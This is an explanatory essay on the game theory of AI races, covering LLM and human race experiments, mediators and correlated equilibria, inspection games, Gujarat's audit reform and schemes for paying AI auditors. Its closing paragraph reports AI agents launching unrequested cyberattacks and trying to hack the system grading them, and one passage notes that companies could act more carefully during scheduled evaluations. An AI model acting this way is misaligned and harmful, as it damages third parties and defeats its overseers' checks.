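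These findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed, and the associations may not be causal. The rules may also explain part of the pattern. A company that is behind risks less by gambling, since a setback can hurt it only if it catches up.

The experiment also had no outsider, and there was nothing for one to reveal, because the screen showed every participant the rival's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The results therefore can't show whether people would have been more careful without this information. They do suggest that what an outsider reveals matters a good deal. If people copy each other, news of a rival's restraint or corner-cutting could spread the same behavior. Fernández Domingos and Han propose testing transparency, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns in later experiments.

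### Language models in the same race

Researchers could run such tests more cheaply if AI models could stand in for people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race and compared the models' choices in the first five rounds with the human data.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
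| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but the rival's previous move was a much weaker predictor of its choices than of human ones. That move carried 48% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted human choices, and only 7% in the one for GPT-5.4-nano. The human players also differed from one another much more than most of the AI models varied from one race to the next.

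The AI players may not have followed the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the race, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Changing a model's instructions to describe its company's executive as a risk-taker instead of cautious raised the model's share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. The human players' measured appetite for risk, by contrast, had almost no connection with their choices.

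Risk did not rise steadily with the number of players in races of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures can't isolate the effect of adding one. Pham and colleagues call all their findings exploratory, and simulated labs of this kind aren't a reliable basis for an outsider planning a real monitoring scheme.

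### Can a careful competitor improve the race?

Someone who worries about the race could enter it and try to set a better example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says this idea, which he calls the "Race to the Top", led to the founding of Anthropic. A careful company publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them. Its reputation also attracts talented people, which pushes rivals to match its practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Once a few recruits have done so, he reports, those companies become much more interested in those practices.

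He also admits to a tension. A leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

In the 2013 model, an ordinary new entrant adds danger in most cases. When teams know nothing about capability, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so a third team joining two others would have to reduce enmity by a third just to leave the danger unchanged, and a sixth team joining five would have to reduce it by a sixth. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. When more firms divide the same pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose by it, because a disaster would also hit a firm that stayed out.

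These results assume that the newcomer behaves like everyone else, but Amodei argues that it won't. The models partly support him if the newcomer can commit itself to caution. In the 2013 model, suppose two teams have full enmity, public capabilities and a gap of 0.2. If both are willing to cut corners, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster to stay in front. If everyone knows that the leader will never give up any safety, its rival can overtake by giving up only slightly more than 0.2. The careful team then loses, but the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also predicts that rivals will slow down when one company makes a credible commitment to caution, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's authors work.

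In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all labs together, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. A company that must stay near the front to keep its influence will also find it hard to promise that it would accept losing the race.

Amodei's evidence that the strategy works comes from his own company, which benefits if people believe it, and nobody can observe how the other labs would have behaved without Anthropic. His account of recruitment makes it plausible that rivals copy practices that help them hire, but it is less clear that they would copy one that would make them lose their place in the race, such as slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can sometimes improve matters. A government-funded project that puts safety first would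 at least not depend on commercial success to survive. A private company could make its promise more believable by letting an outside evaluator check it and report the findings to its rivals.

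## A mediator who can only recommend

A mediator can only recommend an action to each lab and, unlike an evaluator, may have nothing to report. In a game of chicken, such recommendations can make both labs better off and keep them from racing simultaneously.

### A lottery that prevents the worst outcome

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates it with a game of chicken. The game is shown below with two AI labs as the players.

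| | Lab 2 holds back | Lab 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Lab 1 races | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Racing then brings 7p on average, and holding back brings 6p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 4p. The two are equal when p is 2/3, so the lab should race if p is higher than that and hold back if it is lower.

Without a mediator, either one lab races and the other holds back, or both choose at random. In the random equilibrium, each lab holds back with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. Both labs race one time in nine.

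Now suppose a mediator draws one of three equally likely outcomes: both labs hold back, only Lab 1 races, or only Lab 2 races. The mediator publishes these odds but tells each lab only its own part of the result.

A lab that hears "race" knows that its rival heard "hold back", so it gets 7 by racing and would get 6 by holding back. A lab that hears "hold back" knows that its rival is equally likely to have heard either recommendation. It gets 4 on average by holding back (6 or 2) and would get 3.5 by racing (7 or 0). Both labs therefore do best to obey, as long as each expects the other to. They then get 5 each on average and never race at the same time.

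This works only if the mediator keeps the recommendations private. If a lab told to hold back knew that its rival had been told the same, it would race and get 7 instead of 6. It holds back because it can't rule out that its rival is about to race.

In general, a lottery is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying any recommendation while the others obey theirs. Let μ(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends action a to Lab 1 and b to Lab 2, and let u(a, b) be Lab 1's payoff if they obey. For every action a that the mediator might recommend to Lab 1, and every alternative a′,

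Σ_b μ(a, b) [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0.

The bracketed term is what Lab 1 would lose by switching from a to a′ when Lab 2 plays b. The sum weights that loss by how often the mediator recommends a and b together. Lab 2 has conditions of the same form.

These conditions also show how much better the mediator could do. Let h be the probability of recommending that both labs hold back, and r the probability of each of the two outcomes in which only one lab races, so that h + 2r = 1. A lab told to hold back obeys if 6h + 2r is at least 7h, so h can't be more than 2r. The best lottery that treats the labs equally therefore sets h to one half and r to one quarter, and gives each lab 5.25.

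But this lottery is fragile, because a lab told to hold back expects 14/3 whether or not it obeys. If it even slightly suspects that its rival might ignore a recommendation to race, it expects more from racing. Under the one-third lottery, holding back remains the best choice even if the rival ignores up to a third of its recommendations to race. A mediator might sensibly give up some of the extra 0.25 to make the advice more robust.

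The payoffs also cover only the two labs. When the labs choose at random, at least one races 56% of the time. Under the one-third lottery, one races 67% of the time. If a lone racer is as dangerous to the public as two, as Abraham and colleagues assumed, this mediator helps the labs and makes everyone else less safe. The 5.25 lottery lowers the chance of any racing to 50%.

A mediator has to know the payoffs to choose the odds, and nobody knows them for a real AI race. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) studies a mediator who starts without this knowledge and learns by observing which recommendations the players follow. Its method makes few mistakes over a long series of games, but an AI race may not last enough rounds for the mediator to learn.

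### Why advice can't end a prisoner's dilemma

An action is strictly dominated if another action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing strictly dominates holding back. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator never recommends a strictly dominated action.

Take the dilemma from earlier, in which mutual restraint pays 3 each, a lone racer gets 5, a lab left behind gets 0, and mutual racing pays 1 each. Suppose a mediator sometimes recommends that Lab 1 hold back. Lab 1 will obey only if

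μ(hold, hold)(3 − 5) + μ(hold, race)(0 − 1) ≥ 0.

Both brackets are negative. The probabilities can't be negative, and at least one must be positive because the mediator sometimes makes this recommendation. The sum is therefore below zero, and Lab 1 disobeys. The same argument applies to any strictly dominated action in any game, because every bracket is negative there too. The only advice both labs would follow is to race, which they would have done anyway.

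A cleverer lottery doesn't solve this problem. In Aumann's version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who gets the 6 would raise the average to 3 each. But the player who lost the toss would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so they would break the agreement.

People often miss that a mediator who can only recommend must recommend actions that players have their own reasons to take. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to design a lottery that a mediator would use to choose recommendations for robot players, who obeyed only when it served their interests. The volunteers had five attempts at each game and earned money only if the robots followed every recommendation. In two versions of chicken, 93% and 96% found a lottery that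 the robots would obey, but only 18% and 30% found the best one. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37% worked out that they had to recommend mutual defection. Many of the others still put too much weight on cooperation in their final attempt.

The proof applies to a dilemma that the labs play once. If they play it repeatedly, a plan to hold back until the other side races is not dominated, and a mediator can usefully recommend it. A mediator can also help after a partial fine has turned the dilemma into a game of chicken.

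### Letting the mediator choose

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) studied a mediator that can also act on behalf of any player who chooses to let it. It follows a rule that the players know in advance.

Suppose the mediator holds back for both labs if both sign up, but races for a lab that signs up alone. Each lab in the dilemma above now has three choices.

| | Lab 2 signs up | Lab 2 holds back | Lab 2 races |
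|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 signs up | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Lab 1 holds back | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Lab 1 races | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both labs sign up, neither can gain by leaving. A lab that left to race would get 1 instead of 3, because the mediator would race on behalf of the other. Signing up is never worse than racing, and it is better if the rival signs up too. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a lab gains nothing by signing up alone.

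The mediator succeeds here because it lets each lab make its restraint depend on the other's, which neither lab can do alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in larger groups, where several players might abandon an agreement together. They found that mediators of this kind can prevent this in many types of game.

Signing up would be much harder for an AI lab than for a player in a game. The lab would have to give the mediator real control over its pace, perhaps by handing over control of the computing power it uses to train models. Its rival would also want proof that the lab had no secret project elsewhere.

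The mediator must also be willing to race. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, criticizes a related family of models for treating the mediator as an automaton with no wishes of its own, when a real mediator would not deliberately cause a conflict it could prevent. The same objection applies here, because if a lab believes the mediator cares too much about safety to carry out its threat, the lab can leave, race alone and get 5.

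In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) apply the theory of mediators to companies choosing which AI agents to deploy. They consider mediators who limit the companies' options, offer payments, recommend actions or control what the companies know. In one example, two companies need their negotiating agents to use the same format, but each prefers a different one. The mediator promises one company a bonus if it uses its favourite format and the other doesn't. That company will use this format whatever the other does, so the other does best to adopt it too, and the mediator never has to pay the bonus.

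A similar promise would work in the stag hunt described earlier, where a lab gets 0 if it holds back while its rival races and 1 if both race. If a mediator promised 1.5 to any lab left behind, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Both labs would hold back, so neither would be left behind and the mediator would pay nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator would have to pay each lab more than 2 for holding back and keep paying, because the labs would race once the payments stopped.

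Madmon and Tennenholtz point out that such payments need someone who can enforce them. They also note that mediation can take an advantage away from a dominant company, which gives the leader of a race a reason to refuse mediation.

### Do people follow recommendations?

In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) tested private recommendations on people playing chicken. If both players held back, each got 39 points. If only one raced, that player got 48 and the other got 9. If both raced, each got 3. A lottery determined the recommendations. A quarter of the time, both players were told to hold back, and the rest of the time one was told to race and the other to hold back. If everyone had obeyed, each player would have averaged about 31 points.

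*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) reports that people followed about 80% of the recommendations. They earned well over what independent choices would bring, though less than the full 31 points. The recommendations came from the best lottery that treated the two players equally, so it had the same weakness as the 5.25 lottery above. A player who heard "hold back" could expect 21 points whether or not they followed the recommendation.

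Cason and Sharma then had people play against robots that always followed the recommendations. People now followed them more often too, even when another person received the robot's earnings. The earlier disobedience therefore seems to have come from doubt about what other people would do rather than from a dislike of seeing someone else earn more.

Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people would follow any advice or only advice that served their interests. They recruited 192 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, to play 40 rounds of chicken with changing opponents. If both players held back, each got 7. If only one raced, that player got 9 and the other got 3. If both raced, they got nothing. In 20 of the rounds, each person received recommendations drawn from one of four lotteries. Each person's lottery stayed the same throughout, and they knew its odds.

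| Lottery | Payoff if all obey | Recommendations followed | Expected if players ignore them | Both raced | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | – | – | 15.9% | 5.39 |
| One third each: both hold back, or either one races | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 14.0% | 5.44 |
| Coin toss over who races | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 11.3% | 5.65 |
| One races 80%, both race 20% | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 19.2% | 5.18 |
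| Both hold back 80%, one races 20% | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 16.9% | 5.35 |

The one-third lottery and the coin toss clearly influenced people's choices. Both are correlated equilibria, and both have a higher expected payoff than the 5.4 players would get by choosing independently at random. The lottery that sometimes recommends mutual racing is also a correlated equilibrium, but its expected payoff is below 5.4 and it had little effect.

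The last lottery recommended the most restraint and would have paid players the most if they had followed it, but following it isn't an equilibrium. A player told to hold back could be almost 90% sure that the other player had been told the same. If the other player obeyed, racing would earn 8 on average, compared with about 6.6 for holding back. By the last five rounds, people followed only about half of these recommendations, and the overall results were statistically indistinguishable from those without a mediator. A mediator who asks two labs for more restraint than their interests support may therefore achieve nothing.

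Even good advice had a modest effect. Mutual racing became less common but didn't disappear, and the differences in average payoff between the lotteries were not statistically significant. The coin toss had the lowest rate of mutual racing, perhaps because it left players with less to guess. A player who was told "hold back" knew that the other had been told "race". If the other player obeyed, holding back would earn 3 and racing would earn nothing. But a coin toss only decides which lab races, so a mediator who wants both labs to slow down can't rely on it.

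The experiment also suggests that players have difficulty coordinating without a mediator. Aumann had proved that rational players who start with the same beliefs will play a correlated equilibrium even if nobody advises them. The economist Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that such shared beliefs are hard to justify. Duffy and Feltovich found that in the rounds without recommendations, the two players' choices were broadly independent, with no sign of the coordination that a correlated equilibrium can bring.

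The participants were anonymous strangers who earned about $15 each, whereas AI companies know their rivals and have far more at stake. People were also slightly more likely to follow recommendations if doing so had benefited them in earlier rounds. A new mediator in an AI race would have no such record.

### When a mediator's word is believed

In these experiments, a computer drew the recommendations from a published lottery, so the players had little reason to suspect a lie. A human mediator often claims to know something about the other side, and the listener has to decide whether to believe the claim.

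Kydd compares two warnings to show how a mediator's sympathies affect its credibility. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri didn't believe it. Kydd argues that Haig wasn't credible because he sympathised with Britain and would have said the same if Britain had been bluffing. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, and the Russians warned Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so it had no reason to exaggerate the threat.

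More surprisingly, Kydd finds that an impartial mediator who only wants peace is no more credible than Haig. A simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a mediator knows whether the listener's opponent is determined or weak. If the listener doesn't concede, a determined opponent has a 90% chance of fighting and a weak one has a 10% chance. A concession prevents the fight, and a fight lowers the mediator's payoff by 5.

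An impartial mediator doesn't care which side makes concessions. If the opponent is weak, the mediator loses 0.5 on average by telling the truth, because a fight is still possible, and loses nothing by giving a false warning. The mediator will therefore always say the opponent is determined, and the listener learns to ignore the warning.

Now suppose the mediator favours the listener and loses 1 whenever the listener makes a concession. If the opponent is weak, the mediator loses 1 by giving a false warning and 0.5 by telling the truth. If the opponent is determined, it loses 1 by telling the truth and 4.5 by giving false reassurance. Honesty is best for the mediator in both cases, so the listener can believe its warnings. But if the mediator lost more than 4.5 from a concession, it would never recommend one, and its advice would be useless again. In Kydd's full model, the listener chooses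 how much to concede and the mediator's information may be wrong, but the mediator's bias must still fall between a lower and an upper limit for it to be credible.

An organisation that exists only to slow AI down is in a similar position to the impartial mediator. If it warns a lab that a rival will race unless the lab accepts certain terms, the lab may suspect that the organisation would say this whether or not it was true. The lab would find the warning more convincing from someone who wanted it to win.

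Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of international crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that states challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was their ally. This fits Kydd's prediction that biased mediators succeed by getting concessions from the side they favour. But credibility may not be the reason, because an ally can also threaten to withdraw its support. The political scientists Saadia Touval and William Zartman had already argued that mediators succeed mainly through such leverage. Kydd also acknowledges a rival account of the Kosovo case, in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little.

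A mediator also needs its own sources of information. Each side has as much reason to bluff to a mediator as to its opponent, so a mediator that only passes on what it hears adds nothing. Bias can make independent information harder to get, because a mediator close to one side may know little about the other. In an AI race, a mediator could get this information from evaluators inside the companies, if the companies allowed it.

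The right kind of mediator depends on what the rivals are unsure about. In Kydd's 2003 model, they are unsure whether an opponent will give way, which is the main question in chicken. In a stag hunt, each side is unsure whether the other will keep its word. Kydd (2006) finds that a mediator is ineffective at building this trust if it is biased towards one side or cares only about cooperation. In a single round of talks, a mediator is credible only if it has a stake in the issue, holds a moderate position and wouldn't lose too much from conflict. Such a mediator doesn't want either side to exploit the other, so it has a reason not to vouch for a side it distrusts.

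These conditions rule out many possible mediators between Washington and Beijing. But Kydd finds that a mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty can be credible despite limited bias or indifference. An established mediator that expects to handle other disputes therefore has an advantage over one that governments or companies create for a single negotiation.

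## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: the Gujarat experiment

Auditors could supply the independent information that a mediator needs, but in many industries the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports honestly may lose a client. In 2009, economists and the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat ran an experiment with 473 factories and changed this arrangement for about half of them. A simple game helps explain why this change could matter.

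### The inspection game

Game theorists began to study inspection in the 1960s while analysing arms control, and later applied the same ideas to accounting and pollution (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). In the simplest version, a firm decides whether to violate a rule and an auditor decides whether to inspect. The firm gains g from a violation but pays a penalty p if the auditor inspects. An inspection costs the auditor k, and catching a violation earns it r.

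Suppose g is 2, p is 10, k is 1 and r is 4. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff and the second is the auditor's.

| | Auditor inspects | Auditor doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | −8, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Firm complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell is stable, because one side always gains by switching. If the firm violates, the auditor wants to inspect. If the auditor inspects, the firm wants to comply. Once the firm complies, the auditor would rather save the cost of inspecting, and the firm is then tempted to violate again. The only Nash equilibrium is mixed, with each side choosing at random, using probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

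Let x be the probability that the firm violates and y the probability that the auditor inspects. The auditor earns rx − k on average by inspecting and nothing by not inspecting, so it is indifferent when x = k/r, or 25% here. The firm earns g − py on average by violating and nothing by complying, so it is indifferent when y = g/p, or 20%.

The firm's violation rate therefore depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Doubling the penalty to 20 leaves violations at 25% and halves the inspection rate, because the auditor can now deter the firm with fewer inspections. Doubling the auditor's reward to 8 cuts violations to 12.5%. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives the same formulas but cautions that they assume perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise.

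Now suppose the firm hires the auditor, and the auditor loses future business worth 2 for each violation it reports. The auditor's net reward falls from 4 to 2, and the violation rate doubles to 50%. If the lost business is worth more than 3, the auditor never inspects and the firm always violates.

Poor detection has a similar effect. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes a probability λ that an inspection catches a violation. The violation rate is then k/(λr), so an auditor who misses half of all violations also faces a violation rate of 50%.

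Avenhaus and colleagues also consider an inspector that publicly commits to a strategy in advance. In the example, an auditor that commits to inspecting 21% of the time makes violation slightly unprofitable, so the firm complies. The auditor then finds no violations and earns no rewards, but it still has to pay for its inspections. Someone therefore has to pay the auditor for inspecting, regardless of what it finds.

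### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

The Gujarat High Court set up the state's audit system in 1996, after government inspections apparently failed to control pollution. Every year, factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

Under the system's strict rules, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. The regulator could close a polluting factory or cut off its electricity.

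But factories could shop around for a favourable report. Auditors and factories both said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and made little use of them.

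The experiment covered factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
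| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of them |
| Pay for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

The colleges made these "back-checks" without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where it would happen. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The pool's money was raised for the study, so the experiment did not establish who would pay for a permanent scheme.

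### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The regulator never saw the results. The researchers could then compare an auditor's reading with an independent measurement of the same pollutant at the same chimney or outlet.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously clean, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

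The reform reduced these false reports by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings at reformed factories still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reformed system, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result.

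About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. They included factories that had never filed an audit report, since the dirtiest ones might be the most likely to avoid filing. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the reformed audit system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

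The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, from 57% under the old system to about 60% under the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, which were also the most likely to face severe penalties. Closure warnings and disconnections made up fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses when its own inspectors found pollution just above the limit, but more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

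This suggests that honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The auditors could see pollution but had no power to punish it. Each factory was also held responsible for its own readings, so the experiment can't show whether factories would cut pollution because their competitors had, which is what restraint in a race requires.

### Which part of the reform worked?

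Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take money from the factory for a false report. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

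The bonus started a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. Pollution readings in the auditors' reports had been falling at the reformed factories, but when the bonus began they jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to readings at the other factories. This fits the idea that auditors became more honest to earn the bonus. But all the reformed factories moved to the bonus at the same time, so the estimate is reliable only if nothing else changed at that point.

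Back-checks may also have mattered. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at a factory under the old system reported more accurately at other such factories, perhaps because they realised they could now be checked there.

Higher pay alone is a less likely explanation. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more than skipping it. Firms that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever factory they were auditing, but they were more honest only where the new rules applied.

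The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade after two years if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

India has since adopted part of this design nationally. The Environment Audit Rules, which took effect in August 2025, set up a system to certify private auditors, as Enviliance reported in *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*. The scheme assigns auditors at random, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Centre Approves Independent Environment Auditors under Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that it also needs a pooled fund, so that firms don't pay their auditors directly.

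### Paying the auditors of AI companies

In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) ask how a government should pay auditors of AI companies if it can't tell good auditors from bad ones. They expect companies to pay more to auditors who seem likely to judge them favourably, which is one reason to ask who funds evaluators such as METR.

In the model, a high-quality auditor spends 1 unit more than a low-quality one and detects 60% of unsafe behaviour, while a low-quality auditor detects none. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safely to work. Auditors and companies learn by copying their more successful peers.

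Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so the good auditor catches none and loses 1, while a bad auditor breaks even. Auditors gradually stop investing in quality, and companies go back to behaving unsafely.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every auditor 1.2 and takes the money back if the auditor misses unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. A good auditor whose client behaves safely now nets 0.2. A bad auditor loses the payment because its client cuts corners and it fails to notice. Auditors therefore have a reason to invest in quality even when there is no unsafe behaviour to find. Mixing this scheme with bounties works badly, because the incentive to invest in quality collapses if bounties make up a fifth of the payment.

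Government regulators may also fail to do their job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to adopt AI, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. Whenever users adopt AI, regulators receive funding whether or not they enforce the rules, and enforcement costs money. Regulators therefore always do better by not enforcing them, and harsher punishments for developers don't change this.

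Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps only some of the time. Once developers comply, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe development returns. In one simulation, enforcement costs 0.5 and catching an unsafe developer brings a net reward of 1.5. If everyone uses AI, enforcement breaks even when a third of developers are unsafe, which is the ratio k/r in the inspection game. Bounties do worse in Bova and colleagues' model because companies can see how good their auditor is and adjust before it can catch them.

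Alalawi and colleagues find a better outcome when users refuse to adopt AI whose regulator has a bad reputation. A lax regulator then loses its funding. If that funding is worth 4, a regulator gains by enforcing the rules when enforcement costs 0.5, even if every developer already complies, but not when it costs 5. Evaluating advanced AI is expensive, so they suggest that governments build their own expertise and subsidise promising evaluators. Users would also need to know which regulators do good work, and few people can judge that for themselves.

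### When the risk of being caught makes a difference

Even a perfect auditor may have little effect if the penalty for getting caught is too small. *To regulate or not* models a race in which companies earn money each round and the winner also receives a large prize. A company caught ignoring safety loses its earnings for that round but stays in the race.

In one example, the prize is worth 10,000, a safe company needs 100 rounds to win it, and an unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, an unsafe company racing against a safe one gets the equivalent of 150 per round from the prize and 2.4 from its ordinary earnings. Even if an auditor caught it in every round, it would lose less than 2% of its income. If the race took a million rounds, the prize would be worth 0.015 per round, and a company caught in every round would lose almost all of its income.

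Detection therefore deters companies in a long race but does little in a short one. A sanction that slows a company down has more effect when the finish is close. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) study such sanctions in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, but in their model the companies themselves impose them. Slowing an unsafe rival can make the race safer even when it slows the punishing company just as much. The results barely change when unsafe companies also risk being caught and losing a round's earnings.

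Both papers warn that regulation can do more harm than good. In the short race above, companies learn to be safe without regulation if the risk of disaster from ignoring safety is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they cut corners even though they would all do better by playing safe, so regulation helps. Below 33%, they earn more on average by taking the risk, and regulation that slows them down makes them worse off. In a long race, companies may already be too cautious for their own good when the risk is low, and less monitoring can then raise their average payoff.

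These thresholds are a poor guide to public policy because they include only the payoffs of the companies in the race. A 30% chance of disaster looks acceptable only if nobody else is harmed. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to the public, excessive regulation is no longer an important concern in their model.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding safe companies when the risk is unknown and punishing unsafe ones when it is clearly high. But the reward they propose is extra speed, which would undermine an agreement to slow the whole race down.

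### A legal limit and a meter

Gujarat's regulator had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney with the same type of equipment. AI risk has no agreed unit or limit. Two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so a back-check can't easily distinguish a false report from a difference of opinion. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy also requires a reliable answer to check theirs against.

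Bova and colleagues' scheme depends on discovering what auditors have missed, so they propose that governments monitor AI incidents. But if auditing works, there will be few incidents to learn from. They also suggest judging auditors by how well they spot minor lapses, as long as the methods for finding these overlap with the methods for finding serious dangers. Taking back an auditor's fee will be little use if the first sign of a bad audit is a catastrophe.

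Low detection rates also make good auditing expensive. In the inspection game above, an auditor who catches every violation needs a reward of 4 to keep the violation rate at 25%, while one who catches a tenth of them needs a reward of 40.

Far fewer companies build the most advanced AI than run textile factories in Gujarat. When Bova and colleagues reduced the number of AI companies in their model from 50 to 10, paying auditors for vigilance became less effective. Assigning auditors at random would also be harder with only a handful of qualified evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where an auditor needs time to understand a client, and AI may well be such an industry.

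The Gujarat design would transfer best to the parts of AI development that auditors can count or check. Alalawi and colleagues note that computing hardware is easier to monitor than software, data or a trained model. If rivals agreed to limit the computing power they use for training, an auditor could estimate each company's use and compare it with the limit, although computing power is only a rough guide to danger. An auditor could also check whether a company had run the safety tests it promised, without judging whether the model was safe.

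Even good measurements can mislead if the company knows when they will take place. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could turn on its pollution controls for the day. An AI company could likewise be more careful during a scheduled evaluation than afterwards, which is an argument for evaluators who work inside the company and stay there.

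## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei (2026) announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. The first was that AI was doing more of the work of building its own successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance.

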